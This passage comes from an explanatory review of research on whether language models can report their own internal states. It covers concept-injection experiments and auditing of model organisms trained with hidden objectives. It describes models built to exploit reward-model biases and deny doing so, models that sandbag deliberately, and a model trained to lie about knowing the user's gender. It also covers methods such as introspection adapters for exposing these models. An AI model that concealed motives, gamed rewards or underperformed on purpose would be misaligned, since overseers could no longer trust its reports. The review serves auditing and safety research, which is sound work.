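4. Another language model scores the reply. To pass, the reply must be coherent, claim to detect a thought, name the right concept, and make the claim before it mentions the word.
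5. He repeats the trial without an injection. If the model claims to detect a thought this time, that is a false positive.

The rule about order applies Lindsey's internality criterion, because an injection makes the model likely to write about bread, and the model could then infer the injection from its own text.

Lindsey tested vectors for 50 randomly chosen words at many layers and strengths. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of trials, but this is a best case because Lindsey selected the layer and strength that gave the highest score. None of the commercially released models produced a false positive in 100 control trials, although that result is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

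The model usually didn't report weak injections. Strong ones overwhelmed it, and it might write nonsense or describe a speck of dust as if it could see it. Sometimes an injected concept affected what the model wrote even though it denied detecting anything. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it said it detected nothing and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

A model might also pass without introspecting. Injections might make it say "yes" to everything, so Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The number of "yes" answers did not rise. Injecting the concept of bread might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and it might claim to detect an injection as a way to bring the subject up. Lindsey therefore told the model to talk about any concept it chose if it detected nothing. It still passed 18% of 50 trials.

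Opus 4.1 did much worse when nobody had told it about injections. Asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of injection trials and 20% of controls, but only two of the 50 replies to injections suggested that it had recognised the concept. Even in successful replies, the model often described how the thought felt, while the experiment could check only its claim of detection and the name of the concept.

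### Thoughts, text and intentions

Lindsey tested whether an injection makes a model misread its input, as if the word "bread" were on the page. He injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. In some trials he asked what word it was thinking about, and in others he asked it to copy the sentence. All the models did both much better than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The injected concept was therefore available to the model without replacing the text.

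Another experiment resembles studies of choice blindness, in which people defended a choice they had not made. The model was asked to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but Lindsey wrote the answer "bread" in the model's turn. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. It was more likely to say it had meant the word if he had injected the concept of bread while it was reading the sentence. Injecting a different concept, or injecting "bread" after the answer, did not have the same effect.

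The model's judgment of whether it had intended its answer depended partly on its internal state before it answered. This is useful because users sometimes write words into a model's turn to manipulate it. But the experiment also led the model to claim an intention it hadn't had, and then to confabulate a reason why bread had come to mind.

Lindsey also asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about something else, such as aquariums. Their activations moved towards the vector for aquariums, but moved less when he told them not to think about them. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling them to do it. These models did better than those in the neurofeedback experiment, which had to discover the rewarded state from a score and could barely shift their activations. An instruction names the state, so the network may only be carrying the named word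 forward as it copies the sentence. Lindsey grants that shifting activations in this way may not require introspection.

The test of intentions worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the network, while the tests of detecting a concept and of separating it from text worked best at later layers. He therefore thinks it likely that several narrow mechanisms, rather than a general ability, produced these results.

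### A "yes" that does not reach the output

Only Anthropic can alter the activations of Claude models, so other researchers use models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The share of coherent replies that claimed detection ranged from 4 to 54% for Qwen and from 4 to 32% for Llama, depending on the layer. There were no false positives, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so Qwen's true false-positive rate could be nearly 10%.

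Their further controls explain some of Qwen's claims of detection. They asked Qwen whether a different model had received an injection. At many layers, injecting Qwen made it say yes to this as often as to the question about itself. At one of the better layers, it also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the better layers, the question about its own state always produced more "yes" answers than the control questions did. This difference suggests detection, while the remaining "yes" answers reflect a readiness to say yes to strange questions.

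Injections also left traces in trials where the model said no. These can be found with the logit lens, which takes activations from a middle layer and applies the network's final step for turning activations into word probabilities. In trials where Qwen and Llama coherently denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" probability in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in control trials. Later layers reversed this. When Lederman and Mahowald asked ordinary questions whose answer was "no", injections instead made "yes" less likely.

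In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern under stricter conditions. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an opening message and a fixed reply, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. Language models store some of their calculations about earlier text to avoid repeating them. Because the words were the same in every trial, any sign of the injection could reach the model's answer only through these stored calculations.

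When the model was simply asked about an injection, its probability of answering "yes" rose from 0.2% without one to 0.3% with one. A test based on its written answers would have found nothing. But in layers 58 to 62 of the network's 64, the logit lens showed a large difference between the two cases, which shrank sharply in the last few layers.

The wording of the prompt could bring the signal out. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. The model was therefore right about 70% of the time if half the trials contained injections:

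(39.9% + 99.2%) / 2 ≈ 70%

Asking more vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient raised accuracy to between 68% and 84%. Accuracy was highest when the prompt also contained meaningless filler text. With Llama-3.3-70B, the helpful document instead reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%.

An injection may also make a model's answers less certain in general. It hardly affected answers to easy factual questions, but on questions the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points. Under several prompts, it shifted these answers more than answers about the injection. The results show that information about an injection can persist inside a network even when the network outputs that there was none. They don't show how much of the increase in "yes" answers about the injection comes from recognition and how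 much from uncertainty.

### Detecting a thought without knowing its content

If a model detected an injected concept by reading its content, its mistakes should resemble the right answer. A model with "violin" injected might guess "cello". Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen guessed "apple" in 75% of the trials where it claimed detection and named a specific wrong concept. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Qwen's other wrong guesses still tended to be concrete and pleasant, whatever concept had been injected.

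The researchers conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but work out what it is by other means. Steering makes a model inclined to talk about the injected concept, so it sometimes names the concept correctly without reading it from its own state. Consistent with this, the models named the concept correctly much less often when the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began.

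Another experiment improved the naming of injected concepts more than the detection of injections. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's usual reply to the instructions, "Ok", with the concept itself, so that the model seemed to have said "Bread" for no reason. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6 to 24%. The largest increase in detection at any layer was from 23 to 34%. Without an injection, the stray word never led either model to claim detection, so the models were not simply reacting to an odd conversation.

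Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence that points the other way. They injected one of nine concepts and asked the model to choose from a numbered list, which they shuffled between trials. Reading the choice from a late layer, they could identify "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". They summarised this as mutual information, which measures how much the choice reveals about the concept. A perfect choice among nine equally likely concepts would reveal

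log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits

and under the best of 24 prompts the model's choice revealed 1.66 bits, or 52% of that.

Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the concept is still active, not that the model recognises it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. An active concept can make the model more likely to pick the matching item from a list, just as someone who has been thinking about death may pick that word without knowing why. The model's choice was also most informative about the injected concept under a prompt where detection was no better than chance. Models can apparently identify a concept without detecting the injection, or the reverse.

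### How Gemma gets from an injection to "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the path from injection to answer inside Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. Lindsey was one of the team. They used tools called transcoders, which break down a layer's computation into a large number of features, each of which responds to a particular kind of pattern. With injections at layer 37, the model claimed detection in about 39% of trials and never did so without an injection. The process works roughly like this:

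1. In the absence of an injection, a group of features in layers 45 to 61 is active and pushes the answer towards "No". Macar and colleagues call these gates.
2. An injected vector activates other features soon after layer 37, called evidence carriers. Each one responds to a push in its own preferred direction, and responds more as the push gets stronger. Some relate to the concept, such as a feature for astronomy when the concept is "constellations". Others relate to interjections and abrupt changes of subject.
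3. The evidence carriers suppress the gates.
4. If the gates become weak enough, "No" loses its advantage and the model can answer "Yes".

To test this account, the researchers changed the features' activity. When they injected a concept but returned the gates to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed activity into trials without an injection, the model falsely claimed detection in up to 25% of them. Returning the evidence carriers to normal roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. Features that pushed directly towards "Yes" did not matter, so the model says "yes" because the gates that normally make it say "no" are suppressed.

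There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and no small group of them is essential. This lets the model respond to pushes in many directions, which a general bias towards "yes" could not do. If a single direction in activation space meant "yes", and adding "bread minus justice" pushed the model towards "yes", then adding "justice minus bread" would push it towards "no". But for 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts that Macar and colleagues sampled, both differences led the model to claim that it had detected something.

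The mechanism also explains some of the failures. The gates stayed more active after an injection of "monuments", which Gemma never reported, than after an injection of "trees", which it reported 97% of the time. The weaker evidence had affected the model, but not enough to change its default answer.

### Where the default "no" comes from

Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one, so its answers did not depend on whether a thought had been injected. The gates also responded much less to injections in this version of the model.

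Macar and colleagues tested the published intermediate versions of OLMo-3.1-32B to find which stage of training makes the difference. The model gave many false positives after supervised fine-tuning but almost none after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers then tried variations of direct preference optimisation on a version that had completed only supervised fine-tuning.

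| Further training | Detection rate minus false-positive rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Preference optimisation | +14.4 |
| Preference optimisation with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Imitation of the better answers only | −13.5 |
| Preference optimisation with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

A negative number means the model claimed detection more often when there was nothing to detect than when there was something. Training on good answers alone did not help, so the model evidently has to learn from the contrast between good and bad answers. No particular subject was necessary, and training on any one subject gave the model some ability to tell whether there was something to detect. Macar and colleagues do not know why the contrast has this effect.

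Later training makes this ability possible but also hides some of it. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests, and many models also learn to deny having thoughts or inner states, as discussed earlier. Refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations, which researchers can remove. When Macar and colleagues removed it from Gemma, using weaker injections than before, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%. The model detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. False positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

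Whether this is an improvement depends on how common injections are. If they occur in half of all trials, a claim of detection is right

0.638 / (0.638 + 0.073) ≈ 90% of the time.

If they occur in one trial in a hundred, it is right only

(0.01 × 0.638) / (0.01 × 0.638 + 0.99 × 0.073) ≈ 8% of the time.

The unmodified model misses most injections, but its reports are reliable. A supervisor who wants warnings of rare tampering might prefer it to a model with the refusal direction removed, especially since the removal also makes a model more willing to follow harmful instructions.

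Macar and colleagues avoided the false positives with a gentler method. They trained a single vector using 400 concepts and the correct answers, and added it to the model's activations at all times. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by 75 percentage points, and the share of trials in which the model both detected and named the concept rose by 55 points. The vector helped even when concepts were injected at layers after the one where it was added, so the researchers think it mostly strengthens abilities the model already has.

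### A detector made by training

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to detect injections, using 500 concepts, and then tested them on 121 others. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning, and named 71.2% of the concepts. Llama 3 8B detected only 43%. None of the models claimed an injection when there was none.

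Despite the score of 95%, the models had learned only to recognise a certain family of directions, which is narrower than self-knowledge. Rivera and Africa built vectors for the same kinds of concept by ten other methods and gave them all the same size. Detection was at least 67% when a vector pointed in roughly the same direction as the one from the training method, but close to zero when it did not. Gemma 2 9B also ignored 94% of random vectors, as its training had rewarded it for doing, even though a random vector alters the activations as much as a meaningful one does.

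In Gemma, the layers after the injection gradually turned the concept vectors towards one shared direction, which triggered the report. A fixed linear transformation plus a constant predicted most of this change. When the researchers skipped the intervening layers and inserted the predicted result near the end of the network, the probability of a report was almost the same as with a real injection. This mechanism resembles the simple threshold rule that Singh and colleagues imagined, which would let a model report alterations accurately without monitoring any state as its own.

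Detecting an injection did not help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa injected vectors that favoured wrong answers to factual questions. Gemma gave the favoured answer in 14% of trials before the training and 40% after it, and all five models tested became easier to mislead. One reason is that strong injections often made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the intended wrong answer. The training also raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B complied with, without any steering, from 1% to 23%, and lowered Gemma's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 83% to 13%.

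The purchasing agent could therefore correctly report that somebody had pushed it towards supplier B and still order from B. A manager would need a separate safeguard that acted on the report.

### When the prompt does the pushing

In all these experiments, injection trials differ from control trials in two ways. Someone has altered the activations, and the model's state is unusual. The model's reports could depend on either difference. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding a "gaslight condition", in which they used unusual text instead of directly altering the activations. Before the standard question, they told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

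Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced the original result on ordinary trials, with few false positives and a fair number of detections. But they often described the gaslight trials as injections too. This is not clearly a mistake, since the only answers available were an injected thought or nothing, and something had pushed them towards a concept.

Singh and colleagues therefore gave the models a third option, that the text had influenced them. Llama performed close to chance and tended to choose the answer that someone had altered its activations. Qwen-3-32B mostly chose the answer that nothing had happened. Gemma3-27B, the model with the gates, largely reproduced the original result but also failed with three options. Whenever a model passed the original test with a particular prompt wording, it failed the harder, three-option test. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on Claude.

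Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw a related confusion when, in some trials, they falsely told their model that they had retrained its weights and asked whether it detected the change. The model did about as well as when they described the injection correctly. Models do not appear to distinguish one kind of interference from another in their reports.

Failing to identify the source of a thought does not rule out self-monitoring. People can know they have a tune in their head without knowing whether they heard it that morning or remembered it. Success would not prove self-monitoring either, as Singh and colleagues point out, because a model could learn to recognise a telltale mark of an injection. Rivera and Africa's training may have taught something similar to their Gemma model, which correctly named the injected concept in 89% of trials where the prompt suggested a different one. The gaslight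 result therefore refutes the claim that these untrained models' reports track interventions on their activations, but it doesn't settle whether the models monitor their own states.

### An alarm or a monitor

The evidence so far suggests that language models can detect some changes to their internal state without identifying them, much as a smoke alarm responds to a fire without identifying what is burning. This detection is internal and grounded, because it responds to changes that leave the text as it was. It also gives the model privileged access, at least compared with someone who sees only the conversation. But the many guesses of "apple" suggest that it carries little information about what changed.

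Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett, whom Macar and colleagues discuss, describe a general problem they call causal bypassing, in which an intervention causes an accurate report without acting through the state the report describes. For example, injecting a vector for "bread" can make a model say "bread" in this way. Morris and Plunkett consider asking whether the model detects an injection the best existing test against this, because a vector for bread does not itself mean "someone has injected a thought". An alarm would pass this test because it responds to the state, but it would not represent the state as a thought about bread.

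Researchers could tell an alarm from a monitor by injecting something in every trial, so that the state is always unusual, and asking about a property that varies, such as whether the injection came during the first or second of two sentences, or which of two injections was stronger. An alarm that only signals "something is wrong" would do no better than chance. The concept's name would be a poor choice of property, because a lingering concept can produce its own name. According to Macar and colleagues, the researcher Victor Godet first argued that injections merely push models towards "yes", then found above-chance detection on a task that did not require a yes-or-no answer. That bias can't explain his result, but a correct answer could still come from comparing how unusual two places in the text are.

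Behaviour alone may never be enough, and Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process inside the network. If a monitor exists, disabling it should stop the model from reporting a state without changing the state's other effects, much as patients with blindsight can use visual information that they say they don't have. Macar and colleagues found part of this evidence. When they returned the gates to normal activity, detection fell by about three-quarters. But when they made the model begin its reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and complete the sentence, it still named the concept in 46% of trials, compared with 58% before.

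Detection therefore has its own mechanism, but that mechanism could still be an alarm that responds to anything unexpected. The obvious next step is to run the gaslight prompts through Gemma while recording the gates and evidence carriers. If an obsessive prompt suppresses the same gates through the same features, the mechanism is such an alarm. If the gates respond only when the activations do not fit the text, they compare the model's state with its input, which is closer to monitoring.

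### Which states a model can report

Models report some injected concepts far more readily than others. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Macar and colleagues calculated the direction in Gemma's activations that separates the concepts it usually detects from those it usually misses. The logit lens maps one end of this direction to words like "facts" and "knowledge", and the other to "confused" and "ambiguous".

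They also measured how verbalizable each concept was, meaning how strongly its vector pushes the model to write the concept's name. More verbalizable concepts tended to lie towards the detected end of the direction, with a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because a state that is already close to a word is easier to report. But neither verbalizability nor the size of the vector explained detection on its own. A concept's position along the direction accounted for 31% of the variation in detection rates, while the activity of several thousand later features accounted for 62%.

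Nearly all the states in these experiments came from single words, chosen because they are easy to inject and score. A manager may care about other kinds of states. For example, the purchasing agent might slightly prefer whichever supplier appears first, and that preference may have no name and no single vector. It would also have been part of the agent since training, so it would not trigger a mechanism that responds to unexpected activity. Lindsey suggests extending the method to preferences and behavioural tendencies. Until researchers do so, a model's success with a word like "bread" is weak evidence that it could report a bias in its own choices.

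## Tests that train in a known motive and ask the model to state it

If the purchasing agent says it cares most about delivery time, its manager cannot check this, because nobody knows what the agent's training made it care about. Researchers can make such statements checkable by training in the motive themselves. They fine-tune a model until it reliably favours, say, the riskier of two options, confirm this from its choices, and then ask it what it favours. They call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments.

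In the cleanest version of the test, the training examples show the motive without naming it, so the model can't pass by repeating a sentence it read in training.

### Tendencies that the training examples never name

Betley, Bao and colleagues introduced this method in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of either risk-seeking or risk-averse choices, then asked the models about the tendency without showing any examples, according to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). Lindsey reports that one model, when asked to describe its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, answered "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* recounts that another model, trained on examples of insecure computer code, stated that the code it wrote was insecure.

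In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the tasks on openly available models. In the risk task, they trained Gemma 2 9B to prefer, for example, a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller, certain reward. They then asked it whether it preferred risk or safety, how it thought it had learned to choose between lotteries, and how it would rate itself from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). All its answers matched its training. A model trained to write insecure code described itself correctly in 82 to 85% of answers, depending on the fine-tuning method.

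In the remaining task, which was harder to put into words, the model learned to steer a conversation so that the user would say a target word, such as "ring", without using it first. When the researchers asked which word it wanted the user to say, 66 to 72% of its answers fitted "ring". For a model trained on "spring", the share was 56 to 68%.

Bozoukov and colleagues also found that a single steering vector could replace the fine-tuning and produce correct self-descriptions about as often. This weakens the result as evidence of introspection, because the vector stays the same whatever the model is doing. If it pushes the model towards "risk", it does so both when the model chooses a lottery and when it chooses between the words "risk" and "safety". The choice and the description then have a common cause, so the model can describe itself correctly without observing how it chooses.

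Lindsey argues from these results that the models must be using privileged access to their internals, and that the success of a single vector suggests a mechanism like the one that detects injected concepts. Plunkett and colleagues allow that training a model to take risks may also train it to call itself risk-seeking. The vector result fits this simpler explanation at least as well. The answers also show little sign of a general ability. When Bozoukov and colleagues used the risk vector on questions about code, or the code vector on questions about risk, only 10 to 22% of answers were correct.

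Models can sometimes describe a trait that nobody trained in directly. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on trivia questions with wrong answers. Such training can make a model generally toxic, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The models rated themselves as more harmful when misaligned than they did before this training or after further training had corrected them. The ratings were right, but perhaps only because a model that has learned to give wrong answers also gives what it treats as the wrong answer about itself, which is "harmful" for an assistant that normally calls itself harmless.

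### Decision weights that nobody could guess

Describing oneself as risk-seeking takes one word. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report something as detailed as the weights that people gave when they explained how they chose rental homes. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between condominiums. Every option had five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character preferred the option with the higher score:

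score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here w is the weight of an attribute and a is its value on a common scale. Suppose there are only two attributes, and Macbeth gives quiet surroundings a weight of 80 and high ceilings a weight of −60. A condominium that rates 0.9 for quiet and 0.8 for ceiling height scores 72 − 48 = 24. One that rates 0.5 and 0.1 scores 40 − 6 = 34, so he chooses the second, although most buyers would prefer the first.

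The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. They then gave the models new choices to make and calculated which weights best explained them. The calculated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

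Next they trained the models to report better by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new characters with no trained-in preferences, for whom the models had to rely on existing assumptions, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The table gives the correlation between the weights a model reported and the weights that explained its choices.

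| Weights and stage of training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Installed weights, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Installed weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Installed weights, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing weights, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing weights, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense, and the original models' near-zero scores confirm this. The improvement also extended to existing weights, which the researchers had not installed. This is encouraging for Perez and Long's proposal to train models on checkable questions about themselves.

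None of this shows that the models were monitoring their decisions as they made them. Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test for introspection, and that training on the choices may have created a disposition to state the right weights as a side effect. For example, a model could have learned, as a fact about Macbeth, that he dislikes high ceilings, and used that fact both to choose for him and to describe his taste. A reader of Macbeth's 50 choices could do the same. The experiment also lacked an outside model for comparison, like the one Binder and colleagues used, such as another model trained on the same 5,000 choices and asked what weights GPT-4o was using.

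Researchers would have to change how the model decides, without giving it new examples to learn from, and check whether its report changes too in order to separate stored self-knowledge from live monitoring. A purchasing agent that relied on a stored description of itself as a buyer who values fast delivery would still give that description on a day when it picked supplier B because B was first in the list.

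### A model trained to exploit its examiner and deny it

Unlike the models described so far, the one Marks and colleagues built in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) had a reason to hide something. A reward model scores answers during training. If it has a bias, such as giving higher scores to longer answers, the language model can learn to exploit that bias at the user's expense. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit a set of invented biases and to conceal that it was doing so. One of these biases favoured answers that state a country's population in brackets, even where this is irrelevant.

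Other researchers later rebuilt the organism on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, by training it on invented documents and examples of the behaviour, and by training it not to disclose that behaviour. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) asked this version to review answers in which it had exploited a bias, and it never admitted doing so.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to overcome such denials. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers can attach to a network or remove from it. Their method works like this:

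1. They fine-tune hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known behaviour. One copy mentions tidal pools in any context, for instance, and another downplays the risk of fire.
2. They train a single adapter that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour in answer to a general question, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics.
3. They collect descriptions from copies they had held back, score them for accuracy, and train the adapter to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.
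4. They attach the adapter to a model with a behaviour it has not encountered before, and ask the same kind of question.

Researchers attach the same adapter to every model, so it cannot contain the answer for a new one. A correct and specific description must therefore depend on something in the new model.

Over 100 questions, the reward-exploiting organism admitted to 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 was a bias it had started to exploit without having practised doing so in training. Yet it never stated its central aim, to get high scores from reward models. An auditor who heard only the 16 admissions would still have to work out what connected them.

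Shenoy and colleagues also used the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 model organisms that cover 14 kinds of worrying behaviour and were trained not to confess. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 produced at least one correct description of their behaviour. An automated investigator identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

The adapter also produces many false reports. The original Llama model had none of the installed behaviours, but with the adapter attached it often claimed behaviours from the adapter's training set. Another test used two organisms that had learned to underperform deliberately (sandbagging). With the adapter, they claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, but other misaligned organisms that did not sandbag also did so in 15.8% of theirs. Even the true claims usually had the wrong details. In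 a typical answer, the model said it would get questions about current events wrong unless the user gave a password, a pattern from the adapter's training.

### Two more ways to bring out a concealed behaviour

Dietz and colleagues train a second "honest persona" into an adapter that stays switched off while the model answers a user, so the adapter cannot affect the answer. They then switch it on, insert a prompt asking for an honest review, and get a written assessment that ends in "pass" or "fail".

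The best version flagged 96.6% of the responses in which the organism had exploited a bias and 4.7% of those in which it had not. A version trained without any topics related to exploiting rewards did almost as well, at 96.3% and 4.4%. Some reviews named the specific bias, such as the reward model's preference for answers that mention populations.

These figures are for single responses rather than whole models. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once, tried two to four review prompts on it, and reported the best result. Many of the bad responses could also be identified from their text alone. An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B that read the same responses flagged 46.1% of the bad ones and only 1.7% of the good ones. The organism with its honest persona flagged about twice as many bad responses, which suggests that it used information the ordinary model lacked. But some of the gap may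 be due to the ordinary model having no training in writing reviews.

It is also unclear whether the persona reads the states that produced the response. The most accurate versions process the whole conversation again with the adapter on, which changes the activations. In the versions that left the original activations unchanged, either the hit rate fell to 78.0% or the false-alarm rate rose to 22.0%. The organism's training also included documents about the invented biases, so a review that names a bias may be drawing on those documents. The reviews often mentioned a fictional study from Oxford.

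In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested how consistently introspection adapters work. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to have seven hidden behaviours, most of which appeared only in certain circumstances. One model, for example, added a poisonous ingredient only to fish recipes. The share of an introspection adapter's reports that were correct ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the behaviour. Where it failed, more than 95% of its reports described behaviours the model did not have.

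They instead make a separate adapter for each model from the data used to fine-tune it. They subtract the model's average activations on ordinary text from its average activations on that data, which gives a direction for the learned behaviour. They then train the adapter to keep this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. The training also keeps the model describing the behaviour instead of performing it, since a model that had learned to switch into French might otherwise just answer in French. This method produced correct reports for all seven behaviours and about half as many invented ones.

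An auditor who has the fine-tuning data could read it instead. Kutsyk and Zieliński reply that the reports also revealed broad misbehaviour that was not obvious from the data. But their method raises the problem of causal bypassing, as concept injection does. They push the model's activations towards the behaviour, and this could make the model talk about the behaviour without recognising anything about itself. The reports may still be useful to an auditor if so.

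### Innocent models that confess

Models without hidden motives can also confess to having them, which makes a confession weaker evidence. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) put yes-or-no questions to an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and to the reward-exploiting model organism built from it. The ordinary model said it had a hidden objective, had a goal it was not meant to disclose, and aimed to do whatever reward models rate highly. The paper reports four such false confessions among 22 questions, although its text lists five.

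Eleven of the questions in the paper's table describe the organism correctly, so an honest organism would have answered yes to all of them. The organism answered yes to 3, and the ordinary model, for which the right answer was always no, answered yes to 4. The model with the motive therefore said yes no more often than the one without it. The organism also claimed a secret objective to take over the world, which nobody had given it. Both models said they had a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective". Because their answers changed with the adjective, they fail Šekrst's requirement that a report should survive rewording.

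Some ordinary models falsely confess much more often than others. Cooney and colleagues asked three of them about four behaviours from AuditBench, such as making up citations, with 40 questions for each behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed in 17.5 to 20% of cases, while two Qwen models did so in 0 to 2.5%. On 11 questions about sandbagging, Llama 3.3 70B gave three false confessions, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave six, and Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI gave none. The false confessions by Llama 3.3 70B affect much of the research in this area because so many of the model organisms are versions of it.

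### How far one answer should change a belief

An invented example shows what such error rates mean for a manager. Suppose that a company runs 10,000 purchasing agents and that 1% of them, or 100, have a hidden motive. The company asks each agent once whether it has one. Suppose also that 30% of the agents with a hidden motive admit it and 20% of the others falsely confess. Then

true confessions: 100 × 0.30 = 30

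false confessions: 9,900 × 0.20 = 1,980

chance that an agent that confesses has a hidden motive: 30 / (30 + 1,980) ≈ 1.5%

chance that an agent that denies it has one: 70 / (70 + 7,920) ≈ 0.9%

The manager started at 1%, so neither answer should change that estimate much. The next table compares this with a much better test, which catches 97% of agents with a hidden motive and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

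| | Plain question | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a motive that the test flags | 30% | 97% |
| Share without a motive that the test flags | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a hidden motive after a flag | 1.5% | 16% |
| Chance of a hidden motive after no flag | 0.9% | 0.03% |

Even with the better test, five out of six flagged agents don't have the motive, because agents without it are so much more common. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate an agent, but not to conclude that it has the motive. A clean result from the better test is quite reassuring if the test catches 97% of real cases, but nobody has measured its detection rate for motives that arose by accident.

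If an agent tends to say yes to questions about hidden goals, ten confessions from it are little more informative than one. Checking many of its responses may be more informative. A reviewer with error rates like those of the honest persona, given 20 responses from each of two models, would flag about one from an innocent model and about ten from a model that exploits a bias in half of its answers. But this calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated, and a persona with a consistent misunderstanding could flag an innocent model every time.

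### Not knowing, not being able to say, and being trained not to say

When an agent with a hidden motive denies having one, the denial can have quite different causes.

A model may not know its own motive. An agent might favour whichever supplier is first in the list without any part of its network representing this as a preference of its own. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so such an agent is not lying if it denies the preference. They surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly conceal. The team that built one family of sandbagging models wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Those models may give worse answers automatically when a password is missing. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a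 model may likewise invent a statistic without representing it as false. Their honest persona was very bad at catching made-up statistics unless they trained it on that particular fault.

The information may also be present in the network but fail to reach the answer. Shenoy and colleagues looked for this in a version of Qwen3-14B that adds safety warnings about imaginary hazards to its sentences. When they asked the model about itself, words related to the warnings were detectable in its middle layers but faded before the output, and the model did not mention the habit. With an introspection adapter attached, they remained detectable until the final layer and the model reported the habit. Later layers in some models similarly suppressed a "yes" about an injected concept. However, the warning-related words might have reflected the model starting to produce a warning rather than knowledge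 of its habit, since it tends to add such warnings to everything.

Habits with narrow triggers pose a further difficulty. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues, in which models described their habits much less well when the habits appeared only in special circumstances. The state that makes a model poison fish recipes may be inactive when someone asks it a general question about its character.

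Finally, the developers or somebody else may have trained the agent to withhold the answer. The clearest examples come from Cooney and colleagues, who trained some Qwen reasoning models to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, one of these models reasoned that it knew the user's gender but should deny this, and then told the user that it had no information about it.

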